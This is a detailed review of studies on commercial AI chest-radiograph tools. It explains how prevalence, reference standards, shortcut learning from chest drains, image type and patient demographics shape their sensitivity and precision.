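In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues (2026) tested AZchest on 10,456 chest radiographs from 20 countries. The Paris company AZmed makes AZchest, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. About a quarter of the patients were 18 or younger. Two radiologists read each radiograph independently, and a third settled disagreements. None of them saw CT scans, clinical notes or later images.

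AZchest sorts each finding into "presence", "doubt" or "absence". Sultan and colleagues counted "doubt" as positive because they wanted to measure the tool as a safety net, which should miss as few findings as possible. Their results include AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen radiograph with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

| Finding | Prevalence | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
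|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cardiomegaly | 7.8% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 84.6% | 34.8% |
| Pleural effusion | 7.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 86.5% | 35.7% |
| Atelectasis | 6.8% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 87.5% | 35.8% |
| Pneumonia | 5.8% | 97.1% | 96.1% | 88.2% | 33.4% |
| Nodule | 3.8% | 96.1% | 95.5% | 85.0% | 20.1% |
| Pulmonary edema | 3.8% | 96.3% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 24.8% |
| Interstitial pattern (fine lines or dots through the lung) | 3.7% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 87.7% | 23.0% |
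| Consolidation | 3.4% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 85.8% | 18.9% |
| Pneumothorax | 2.4% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 89.4% | 18.2% |
| Enlarged lymph nodes in the central chest | 2.3% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 87.5% | 15.3% |
| Widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) | 1.9% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 86.6% | 12.2% |
| Lung cavity | 1.5% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 87.5% | 10.6% |
| Tuberculosis | 1.2% | 96.4% | 95.2% | 87.2% | 8.3% |

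Sensitivity and specificity vary little between rows, so precision closely follows prevalence. The error rates for effusion and tuberculosis are nearly the same, and their AUROCs differ by less than one percentage point. But effusion was six times as common, and about one in three effusion alarms was correct, compared with one in 12 tuberculosis alarms. The tuberculosis AUROC of 96.4% doesn't reflect this difference because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence.

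Precision may be even lower than 8.3% in most of the countries in the study. Most of the tuberculosis cases came from India, which supplied about a tenth of the radiographs, so prevalence in the other 19 countries combined was below 0.7%. With the same error rates, precision there would be 5% or less.

Sultan and colleagues attribute the low precision for tuberculosis and lung cavities to the rarity of these findings, but acknowledge that their thresholds also let more false positives through. The extra false positives have a large effect on precision for pneumothorax. Its prevalence was similar in Sultan's and Basar's studies (2.4% and 2.2%), but precision was 18% for AZchest and 48% for hChestXR. AZchest flagged 10.6% of radiographs without a pneumothorax, and hChestXR flagged 2.3%. Different patients and reference standards could account for some of that gap, so it doesn't prove that hChestXR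 is the better detector. It does show that precision can be well above 18% at a prevalence of about 2%.

Counting "doubt" as positive must have lowered specificity, but Sultan and colleagues give no results for "presence" alone. A hospital that displayed only definite findings would see fewer false alarms and more misses, but the size of each change is unknown. With "doubt" counted as positive, the 13 chest findings together produced about 160 false alarms per 100 radiographs.

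They also present the NPV, above 99% for every finding, as proof that the tool can reliably rule disease out. The sensitivities of 94% to 98% are better evidence, because a tool that always answered "absent" would have an NPV of 98.8% for tuberculosis. But the sensitivities may be overestimated, because any small pneumothorax that both the radiologists and the software missed counted as a true negative, whereas a CT might have shown it.

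### hChestXR against an emergency physician

In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) compared hChestXR with a single emergency physician on the same radiographs. The 920 patients came from the emergency department of a teaching hospital in Mardin, Turkey, and each had a CT within four hours of the radiograph. The routine CT report was the reference standard. The physician, a specialist with ten years of experience, read the radiographs without any information about the patients.

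In the table, each set of three counts gives true positives, false positives and misses. The precision figures follow from those counts.

| Finding | Prevalence | hChestXR counts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Physician counts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Consolidation | 27.1% | 186 / 36 / 63 | 74.7% | 94.6% | 84% | 168 / 68 / 81 | 67.5% | 89.9% | 71% |
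| Lung opacity | 27.1% | 189 / 29 / 60 | 75.9% | 95.7% | 87% | 190 / 95 / 59 | 76.3% | 85.8% | 67% |
| Pleural effusion | 23.6% | 178 / 30 / 39 | 82.0% | 95.7% | 86% | 155 / 59 / 62 | 71.4% | 91.6% | 72% |
| Atelectasis | 16.6% | 89 / 29 / 64 | 58.2% | 96.2% | 75% | 85 / 69 / 68 | 55.6% | 91.0% | 55% |
| Rib fracture | 11.0% | 78 / 9 / 23 | 77.2% | 98.9% | 90% | 47 / 17 / 54 | 46.5% | 97.9% | 73% |
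| Pulmonary edema | 10.9% | 58 / 35 / 42 | 58.0% | 95.7% | 62% | 54 / 106 / 46 | 54.0% | 87.1% | 34% |
| Nodule or mass | 10.7% | 62 / 11 / 36 | 63.3% | 98.7% | 85% | 32 / 25 / 66 | 32.7% | 97.0% | 56% |
| Pneumothorax | 7.1% | 59 / 2 / 6 | 90.8% | 99.8% | 97% | 33 / 23 / 32 | 50.8% | 97.3% | 59% |

The physician missed about half of the pneumothoraces, and hChestXR missed one in 11. It also found many more nodules and rib fractures than the physician did. For the other five findings, the difference in sensitivity could have been due to chance after Damar and Yaman corrected for making eight comparisons. The software's clearer advantage on those findings was that it raised fewer false alarms, such as 35 for pulmonary edema compared with the physician's 106.

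One physician can't represent emergency physicians in general, and a doctor who knows that a patient has sudden chest pain will look harder for a pneumothorax. The comparison is still useful because it shows the software's errors alongside a doctor's on the same films. The physician also had low precision on edema, with two in three of those calls wrong.

The two readers also missed different patients. Of the 65 pneumothoraces, hChestXR alone found 31, the physician alone found five, both found 28, and both missed one. Damar and Yaman calculated the results of counting a flag from either reader as positive. For pneumothorax, sensitivity would rise to 98.5% and specificity would fall to 97.1%. This would find five more pneumothoraces than the software alone but add 23 false alarms, and precision would fall from 97% to 72%. Nodules were harder to find, and both readers missed 22 of 98. These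 combined results were calculated from separate readings, so they don't show how a physician would respond to the software's output.

### Why precision was 48% at the four hospitals and 97% in Mardin

Both groups used version 1 of hChestXR at the manufacturer's threshold and found almost the same sensitivity for pneumothorax. Prevalence was three times as high in Mardin, but this doesn't fully explain the difference in precision. The error rates from the four hospitals would give a precision of about 75% at Mardin's prevalence of 7.1%.

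The odds that a pneumothorax alarm from hChestXR was correct were 19 to 21 at the four hospitals and 59 to 2 in Mardin, about 33 times as high. Higher prevalence in Mardin accounts for a factor of 3.3, and a higher positive likelihood ratio accounts for the remaining factor of 9.8. The likelihood ratio was higher almost entirely because there were fewer false alarms. hChestXR flagged 2.3% of radiographs without a pneumothorax at the four hospitals and 0.23% in Mardin.

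There were only two false alarms, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for specificity in Mardin is 99.2% to 99.9%, well above the 97.7% at the four hospitals.

The groups used different scoring rules. Damar and Yaman did not check where the software drew its box, so a flag on the wrong side of the chest could count as correct. That rule can't have affected the pneumothorax results much. All 21 false alarms in Basar's counts were among the 919 radiographs without a visible pneumothorax, so a strict location check can have removed at most two true positives.

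Whether a finding had to be visible on the radiograph could matter more. If the CT showed a pneumothorax that the readers judged invisible on the radiograph, Basar and colleagues treated it as absent, so a flag counted as a false alarm. Damar and Yaman counted everything in the CT report, even findings that the radiologist called "possible", so the same flag would have been correct. Their rule should also produce more misses, because some abnormalities on CT don't show on a radiograph. The results for several findings fit this, with lower sensitivity in Mardin than at the four hospitals for nodules (63% against 77%), edema (58% against 74%) and fractures (77% against 91%).

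For pneumothorax, though, sensitivity did not fall. Either the software or the physician flagged 64 of the 65 cases, so few of Mardin's pneumothoraces can have been too small to see. The visibility rule therefore probably explains less of the gap for pneumothorax than for nodules.

The remaining differences are in the patients and images. Damar and Yaman's patients in Mardin were all emergency cases, nearly a third of them with injuries, while Basar's group included any adult who had both a radiograph and a CT. Damar and Yaman accepted only PA films, not portable AP ones, while Basar's group accepted both views. The CT and radiograph were also much closer together in Mardin, at most four hours apart instead of two days, so a pneumothorax had less time to appear or resolve between them. Damar and Yaman excluded anyone who had a chest drain inserted between the two images.

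Another possible bias would act in the opposite direction. Emergency doctors in Mardin could see the software's output during routine care, so an alarm may have prompted some of the CTs. The study would then have included more true and false alarms but left out some of the missed cases. This could have inflated sensitivity, but it would not explain such a high specificity.

Neither group measured how much any of these differences contributed. Pneumothorax specificity ranged from 96% to 100% across the hospitals in Basar and colleagues' study, so a change of site alone can shift the false-alarm rate as much as the move to Mardin did. A buyer would expect one false pneumothorax alarm in 30 based on Damar and Yaman's results, but one in two based on those of Basar and colleagues.

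### Cardiomegaly

AZchest produced many false alarms for cardiomegaly but missed few cases. ChestEye, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, had the opposite problem. Gobira, Moreira do Amaral and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, tested it on 1,470 patients, nearly all outpatients, at a public hospital in São Paulo. They compared its results with the radiologists' routine reports, using a language model and text-matching rules to extract the findings from the reports.

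| Finding | Cases (prevalence) | True positives | False positives | Missed | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Enlarged heart | 116 (7.9%) | 29 | 20 | 87 | 25% | 59% |
| Nodule | 65 (4.4%) | 36 | 58 | 29 | 55% | 38% |
| Interstitial markings | 61 (4.1%) | 19 | 38 | 42 | 31% | 33% |
| Pleural effusion | 20 (1.4%) | 13 | 16 | 7 | 65% | 45% |
| Linear atelectasis | 15 (1.0%) | 2 | 5 | 13 | 13% | 29% |
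| Consolidation | 14 (1.0%) | 7 | 45 | 7 | 50% | 13% |
| Pneumothorax | 1 (0.07%) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

ChestEye missed 75% of enlarged hearts but was 93% accurate. A program that never reported an enlarged heart would have been 92% accurate. AZchest missed only 2%, and enlarged hearts were equally common in both studies, so prevalence can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that AZchest used a much lower threshold, which would also explain why its specificity was 84.6% and ChestEye's was 98.5%. Another is that ChestEye's labels came from routine reports, in which radiologists may mention a slightly large heart in passing. Each mention that ChestEye did not match counted as a miss.

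Gobira and colleagues single out pneumothorax and tuberculosis as accurately identified, but their 1,470 patients included only one case of pneumothorax and five of tuberculosis. Their 95% confidence interval for pneumothorax sensitivity runs from 2.5% to 100%. The absence of false positives for either finding is better evidence of accuracy, because it is based on more than 1,400 radiographs.

A finding that is common in one group of patients can be rare in another. Effusion was rarer in these outpatients than pneumothorax was in Basar's hospital patients, and fewer than half of the effusion alarms were correct.

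Other tests of cardiomegaly detection gave better results but are weaker evidence. Castilla, D’Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, report an AUROC of 96.8% for cardiomegaly with TRIA, a Brazilian tool whose manufacturer funded the study. They built the sample from 568 normal and 477 abnormal radiographs and chose the thresholds on those same images, so the sensitivity and specificity are probably higher than they would be on new patients.

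Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, report that Lunit INSIGHT CXR detected cardiomegaly with a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 99.3% on 500 radiographs from a Rome clinic. The senior radiologist who set the reference standard could see the software's output, which makes agreement more likely. The reported sensitivity is also inconsistent with the paper's counts. Lunit flagged 43 enlarged hearts and the radiologist reported 56, so sensitivity could not have exceeded 77%.

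A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a tool will find enlarged hearts at its working threshold. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two research classifiers on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At the same threshold, one classifier found 41% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 14% at Stanford, although its AUROC at Stanford was above 82%. Across 12 findings and three test sets, between 47% and 66% of the two classifiers' alarms were false, so frequent false alarms are not confined to commercial products.

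### Which findings suffer from misses and which from false alarms

The next table gives sensitivity, then precision, for the four sets of results on commercial tools that have full figures. The last column is a judgement that gives most weight to the two studies with CT. AZchest's high sensitivities count for less because its reference standard could not reveal abnormalities that the radiologists missed.

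| Finding | hChestXR, four hospitals | hChestXR, Mardin | AZchest | ChestEye | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% / 48% | 91% / 97% | 95% / 18% | one case | Precision |
| Fracture | 91% / 58% | 77% / 90% | – | – | Precision where fractures are rare |
| Pleural effusion | 84% / 63% | 82% / 86% | 97% / 36% | 65% / 45% | Precision, with some misses |
| Cardiomegaly | – | – | 98% / 35% | 25% / 59% | Either, depending on the tool |
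| Consolidation | 77% / 49% | 75% / 84% | 95% / 19% | 50% / 13% | Both |
| Nodule or mass | 77% / 43% | 63% / 85% | 96% / 20% | 55% / 38% | Both |
| Pulmonary edema | 74% / 43% | 58% / 62% | 96% / 25% | – | Both |
| Atelectasis | 64% / 56% | 58% / 75% | 95% / 36% | 13% / 29% | Sensitivity |

Pneumothorax is the clearest example of a rare finding that software detects well but flags too often. In all three larger studies, sensitivity was at least 90%, while precision ranged from 18% to 97%. A Danish comparison of four commercial tools, summarised by Giuliani and colleagues, also found high sensitivity and notably lower precision.

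hChestXR missed about one in six effusions in both CT studies, even though effusions seem easy to detect because they are common in hospitals and often large. In Alicante, ChestView missed 27 of 58 effusions. Precision for effusion is usually better than for pneumothorax in the same hospital, mainly because more patients have an effusion, but this advantage disappears in outpatient clinics.

At the four hospitals, hChestXR missed about a quarter of the cases of consolidation and of edema, and more than half of its alarms were false. For both findings, a different threshold would mostly reduce one type of error while increasing the other. Mardin's results were better on false alarms but no better on misses.

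Nodules have the same two weaknesses, and there is evidence beyond these four sets of results. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, an adult tool applied to 958 children's radiographs found eight of nine nodules and raised 61 false alarms, a precision of 12%. For lung cancer, *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026) describes a test of seven commercial tools on 5,235 patients, 1.4% of whom had the disease. Sensitivity ranged from 21% to 78% and specificity from 59% to 98%. Even a tool that combined the best sensitivity with the best specificity would have a precision of only about 41%.

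Atelectasis had the lowest sensitivity of any finding in Basar's study and nearly the lowest in Mardin, where hChestXR missed 64 of 153 cases and the physician missed 68. Each found many cases that the other missed, and together they missed 26.

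## Which patients and images lower a tool's score for the same finding?

Sensitivity is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose a tool finds 97.4% of large pneumothoraces and 44.9% of small ones. With the same software and threshold, its measured sensitivity would be 82% at a hospital where 70% of pneumothoraces are large, and 50% at a hospital where 10% are large. Specificity is also an average, over clear and confusing radiographs.

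Test sets rarely label the groups of patients and images that lower a tool's score. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets within a finding that can affect a model's results. In one of their examples, a hip fracture model had a sensitivity of 98% overall but 90% for subtle fractures, which barely affected the average because they made up only 6% of the cases.

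### Large and small pneumothoraces

The two pneumothorax sensitivities above come from *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of Tokyo Hospital. The researchers tested CXR-AID, Fujifilm software that marks suspicious areas with a coloured heat map. They chose emergency and intensive-care patients who had a CT scan and a supine (face-up) radiograph within six hours of each other. An intensivist and a radiologist used the CT to decide whether a pneumothorax was present, where it lay and how wide it was. They scored each side of the chest separately. The study excluded 22 sides in which doctors had inserted a drain between the two images, leaving 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without.

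| Pneumothoraces | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 61.0% | 50.6–70.4% |
| Wider than 35 mm on CT | 97.4% | 83.6–99.6% |
| 35 mm or less | 44.9% | 33.3–57.1% |
| Air in the upper lung zone | 69.5% | 59.3–78.1% |
| Air in the lower lung zone | 37.5% | 27.3–48.8% |

The 35 mm limit comes from trauma care, where earlier research found that doctors could safely observe smaller pneumothoraces without inserting a drain. The overall figure of 61% therefore understates how well CXR-AID finds the cases most likely to need a drain. Small pneumothoraces still matter, especially in patients on a ventilator, because pressure from the ventilator can make them grow. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a negative result doesn't exclude a pneumothorax.

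The difference between lung zones arises because, when a patient lies face up, air in the lower chest collects mainly in front of the lung or towards the middle, so it often leaves no visible lung edge at the side. Air at the top of the lung is more likely to leave one. Each extra 10 mm of air at the top multiplied the odds of detection by 4.3, compared with 1.3 at the base. If the patient was rotated, the odds of detection were about a sixth of those for a patient who was not.

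Specificity was 94.3%, but this depends partly on the specialists' judgement. CXR-AID also marks nodules and consolidation, and its heat map doesn't show which finding a mark refers to, so the specialists had to decide whether each mark on a side of the chest without a pneumothorax counted as a false pneumothorax alarm. A quarter of the sides in the study had a pneumothorax. If only 2% did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%.

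### Crowded radiographs and bedside films

Other abnormalities on the same radiograph can also cause errors. The best-known evidence is the Danish comparison of four commercial tools that Giuliani and colleagues summarise. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the test on 2,040 adults from four hospitals, with a median age of 72. The tools were Annalise Enterprise CXR, SmartUrgences, ChestEye and AI-Rad Companion, in versions that are now several years old. Healio's *AI tools result in more false-positive findings on chest X-rays vs. radiologists* (2023) gives these ranges across the tools:

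| Finding | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity, at most one finding on the image | Specificity, four or more findings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airspace disease | 72–91% | 37–55% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax | 63–90% | 60–86% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Pleural effusion | 62–95% | 56–84% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

Airspace disease is a broad term for white areas in the lung, such as those from pneumonia or edema. The tool with the lowest specificity wrongly flagged airspace disease on 73% of radiographs that didn't show it but were crowded with other findings. Such radiographs made up about a quarter of those without airspace disease. Scarring and other abnormalities can look like pneumonia, and all four tools flagged one patient's lung fibrosis as airspace disease.

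Specificity for pneumothorax fell from 99% to 96%, which quadruples the false alarms. RSNA puts the tools' precision for pneumothorax at 56–86%, compared with 96% for the radiologists' reports. Healio gives a slightly higher figure for the bottom of the tools' range. The radiologists had an advantage because they could see the patient's history and earlier images.

The sample included 78 pneumothoraces, a prevalence of 3.8%. At the 0.5% prevalence seen in Tilburg, the same error rates would lower precision from 56–86% to about 14–44%. AI-Rad Companion's results in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* fit this pattern. Prevalence there was 2.0%, and the tool's precision for pneumothorax was between 23% and 31% at every cut-off.

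Newer studies still find lower performance on difficult images. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two unnamed commercial tools on 1,707 radiographs from a hospital in Ankara, using CT to confirm the findings. Specificity for airspace disease fell from 95% on standing PA films to 82% on portable AP films for one tool, and from 94% to 86% for the other. Portable films are often of poorer quality, and the patients are usually sicker, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop is due to the image and how much to the illness.

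The drop on portable films varied by finding and product. One tool found 86% of visible effusions on PA films and 83% on portable films, a difference that could be due to chance. The other found 72% on PA films and 45% on portable films. For effusion, this second tool was slightly more accurate than the first on PA films but much less accurate on portable ones, so a hospital that relied on the combined results could choose the wrong product for its intensive-care unit. Precision for pneumothorax was 38% for one tool and 4% for the other, although only 20 pneumothoraces were visible on the radiographs.

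### Common causes of false alarms

In the Tokyo study, CXR-AID raised 19 false alarms for pneumothorax. Skin folds caused ten of them, because a fold of loose skin pressed against the detector can produce a line that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. Bullae, which are large air pockets within a diseased lung, caused four. Medical devices outside the body caused two, air under the skin caused two, and changes after surgery caused one.

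Skin folds also caused errors in the Danish study, where all four tools flagged the same fold as a pneumothorax. A tool can rank radiographs with skin folds well overall and still raise false alarms on some. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a recent version of Lunit INSIGHT CXR on 125 radiographs, deliberately including many with skin folds, and found an AUROC of 0.965. They also cite a 2022 study by Hillis and colleagues, in which another commercial tool had an AUROC of 0.964 on radiographs with skin folds and 0.982 on those without. Ho and colleagues take this as evidence that well-trained models are fairly resistant to such artifacts. But in the Hillis study, the chance of ranking a radiograph without a pneumothorax above one with a pneumothorax was twice as high when skin folds were present (3.6% versus 1.8%).

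Signs that often accompany a pneumothorax can also cause false alarms. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* reports that the Annalise tool in the Hillis study had a specificity below 80% in some groups of patients with rib fractures, air under the skin or signs of chest surgery. Hillis and colleagues suggest that the model used these signs as evidence of a pneumothorax, even in patients whose pneumothorax had resolved.

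An alarm can be more reliable when a second finding is present. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Factors for increasing positive predictive value of pneumothorax detection on chest radiographs*, found that pleural effusion was associated with about five times the odds that a pneumothorax alarm was correct. Precision depends on how often the two findings occur together and how often the second one causes a false alarm.

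### Chest drains as a shortcut

A classifier may give a pneumothorax a lower score when the image shows no chest drain, the tube doctors often insert to let the air out. Radiographs taken after the drain is inserted may still show some air, so the drain and the pneumothorax label often occur together in training data. The drain is a sharp, bright line and much easier to detect than the faint edge of a lung, so a network can reduce its training error by giving high scores to images with drains. Relying on a feature that accompanies the finding but isn't part of it is called shortcut learning. A model that does this may do well on a test set full of treated patients but miss an untreated pneumothorax.

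Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained on the NIH dataset was worse at detecting pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled the test cases for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothoraces. The AUROC was 0.94 and precision was 90% for cases with a drain, compared with 0.77 and 60% for those without. The overall AUROC was 0.87, which obscured the network's weaker performance on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

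Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, studied the effect of chest drains using 3,062 supine radiographs from Munich. For one-sided pneumothorax, a prototype trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.77 with a drain present and 0.60 without one. In the hardest test, it did no better than chance at distinguishing patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax.

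For a later prototype, the researchers outlined the pneumothorax on every positive training image to train the network to locate the finding as well as detect it. The AUROC rose to 0.89 on images with a drain and 0.83 on images without one, and the gap between the two narrowed. The outlines may not account for all of the improvement, because the later prototype was also trained on images from more hospitals.

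More recent models can learn the same shortcut. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of the radiographs with a pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 25% of those without. A standard network reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern. On images that broke it, the AUROC was 0.23, far worse than guessing, because the network usually ranked images with a drain but no pneumothorax above images with a pneumothorax but no drain. A classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large pretrained medical image model, also gave scores that were too high for patients with drains and too low for those without.

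In the artificial training set, the odds of a pneumothorax were nine times as high with a drain as without one. This link was not unusually strong, since the corresponding ratio for one-sided pneumothorax in the Munich data was about 20.

Kina and Petersen then adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. The AUROC became 0.73 on both kinds of test image. The network had therefore learned something about the pneumothorax itself, but its reliance on drains had hidden this. The adjustment requires data on whether each new patient has a drain. Each test set contained just 100 images.

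MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and text, also shows evidence of the shortcut, although researchers had not deliberately trained it on such a pattern. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that, among NIH radiographs without a pneumothorax, those with a drain received higher pneumothorax scores on average.

CXR-AID did not show this problem in the Tokyo study, where it found 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a drain (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%). The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but a gap as large as the early NIH model's would probably have been visible.

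### Sex, age and ethnic group

Error rates can also differ between groups of patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. In that study, chest X-ray models were more likely to classify patients with a finding as having none if the patients were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

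Other researchers questioned how to interpret the result. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that groups also differ in how common disease is and how accurate the labels are. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to account for differences in age, disease prevalence and the number of patients from each racial group, some of the gaps in error rates shrank.

Prevalence can affect these gaps because a network can often detect a patient's group from the image. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a simple classifier using a chest X-ray network's internal features predicted patients' demographics with an AUROC of 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race. If a finding is rarer in one group, a network may learn to give that group lower scores, just as it can learn to give lower scores to patients without drains. With a single threshold, the tool would then miss more findings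 in that group and produce fewer false alarms.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this pattern was common. They built 117 classifiers, one for each combination of nine image models and 13 findings, and gave each classifier a single threshold for all patients. They compared racial groups within the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR and within Stanford. No classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between groups at either hospital, but the false-positive rate differed significantly for 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median gap across all the classifiers between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 radiographs without the finding. At Stanford, it was six.

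Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, Hispanic or Latino patients had a median false-positive rate of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. The evidence on missed findings is weaker, because no racial difference in sensitivity was statistically significant within either hospital. The AUROC results also can't rule out differences in how well the classifiers ranked patients within each group, because a typical test in Boston could detect only gaps larger than about 0.08.

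The results support part of the critics' argument. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all the hospitals, 40 classifiers showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, but the difference disappeared within each of the two hospitals that recorded race. Differences between insurance groups also mostly disappeared when the researchers compared patients of similar age. Racial differences in false alarms, however, remained significant in 88 classifiers after the researchers accounted for hospital, age and the direction of the X-ray beam.

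That analysis did not match the groups for prevalence or correct the labels, so it can't show how much prevalence or label errors contribute. If radiologists omit a finding from their reports more often for one group, correct alarms in that group will more often be counted as false. The choice of score can also exaggerate a gap. *From Detection to Mitigation* reports larger differences between racial groups than between the sexes in AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. But AUPRC tends to rise with prevalence, which varied substantially by race and very little by sex.

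The false-positive rate differed significantly between the sexes in 93 of the 117 classifiers in Boston and 55 at Stanford, again without a significant difference in AUROC. In both hospitals, the sex with fewer false alarms usually had lower sensitivity too. AUROC did differ in a Spanish dataset, where seven of the nine cardiomegaly classifiers had a higher AUROC in women.

Age had a stronger effect on the ranking itself. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers, so setting a separate threshold for each group would not remove the whole difference. The review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes an extreme case, in which a commercial tool designed for adults found only half of the pneumothoraces in children aged two or under at its adult threshold of 15%. Lowering the threshold to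 11% raised sensitivity only to 60%.

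## How much do the scores depend on who labelled the images?

A tool's measured sensitivity can change by 20 percentage points when evaluators change only the reference standard. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, scored the same output from Lunit INSIGHT CXR in several ways. Sensitivity was 70% when every important abnormality on CT counted as a case, and 90% when only those that radiologists could clearly see on the radiograph counted. Precision fell from 24% to 11%.

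### What each reference standard misses

Most large public datasets take their labels from radiology reports. ChestX-ray14, the NIH dataset, contains 112,120 frontal radiographs, and its developers used software to search the matching reports for 14 findings. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR both use a program called the CheXpert labeller. Such programs look for keywords and for negations such as "no evidence of", but they make mistakes. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) show a MIMIC-CXR report that the labeller marked as positive for pneumonia, although it ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

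Even perfect text extraction would leave gaps in the labels, because a report doesn't list everything the image shows. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last film, or leave out an enlarged heart that the referring doctor already knows about. If a tool flags that heart, the evaluator counts a false alarm, so precision looks too low. If a label records a finding that isn't there, the evaluator counts a miss when the tool correctly leaves the radiograph unflagged, so sensitivity looks too low.

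Having experts label the images directly avoids the problem of findings left out of reports. *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* describes VinDr-CXR, a set of 18,000 radiographs from two Vietnamese hospitals. Three radiologists independently labelled each training image, and five reached a consensus on each test image. But readers can still miss findings. As with AZchest, sensitivity looks too high if they miss the same cases as the tool. If the tool correctly flags a case that they missed, that result counts as a false positive.

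CT shows far more than a radiograph, but counting findings that nobody could see on the radiograph lowers the classifier's measured sensitivity, as may have happened with nodules in Mardin. Using CT as the reference standard also restricts the test to people who had a CT.

Basar and colleagues' visibility rule avoids the first problem. It excluded the smallest nodules, thin strips of atelectasis, traces of pleural fluid and anything hidden behind the heart or another abnormality. The rule raises sensitivity but lowers precision somewhat, and it depends on judgement. The readers at each hospital decided together what was visible, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed. Basar and colleagues accept that some of the software's apparent errors may be errors in the reference standard.

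### Why false labels hurt rare findings most

Suppose 100 of 10,000 radiographs truly show a pneumothorax, and a classifier flags exactly those 100. If the labels wrongly mark 1% of the other 9,900 as positive, they add 99 false cases to the 100 real ones. The classifier then appears to find only 100 of 199 cases, a sensitivity of about 50%. Its AUROC drops from 1 to about 0.75, because about half of the radiographs labelled positive show no pneumothorax and rank above those labelled negative only half the time.

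Now suppose the labels contain no false cases but miss 20% of the real ones. The classifier still flags 100 radiographs, but only 80 of them are labelled as cases, so its measured precision is 80%.

If 2,000 of the 10,000 radiographs showed the finding, the same two error rates would give a sensitivity of 96% and a precision of 80%. False positive labels distort the scores more when the finding is rarer, as the earlier example at prevalences of 0.5% and 20% also showed. Rarity does not increase the effect of missing labels. Labelling software is also a classifier, so at a prevalence of 1%, a false-positive rate of 1% means that about half of its positive labels are wrong.

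Real tools and real labels both make errors of both types. Let a be the share of true cases that the labels mark as positive, and b the share of radiographs without the finding that they mark as positive. If the labels and the tool make their errors independently, then:

Measured sensitivity = [Se × a × p + (1 − Sp) × b × (1 − p)] / [a × p + b × (1 − p)]

Measured precision = [Se × a × p + (1 − Sp) × b × (1 − p)] / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

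The table applies these formulas to a tool with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, scored against labels that miss 20% of cases and wrongly mark 1% of images without the finding as positive.

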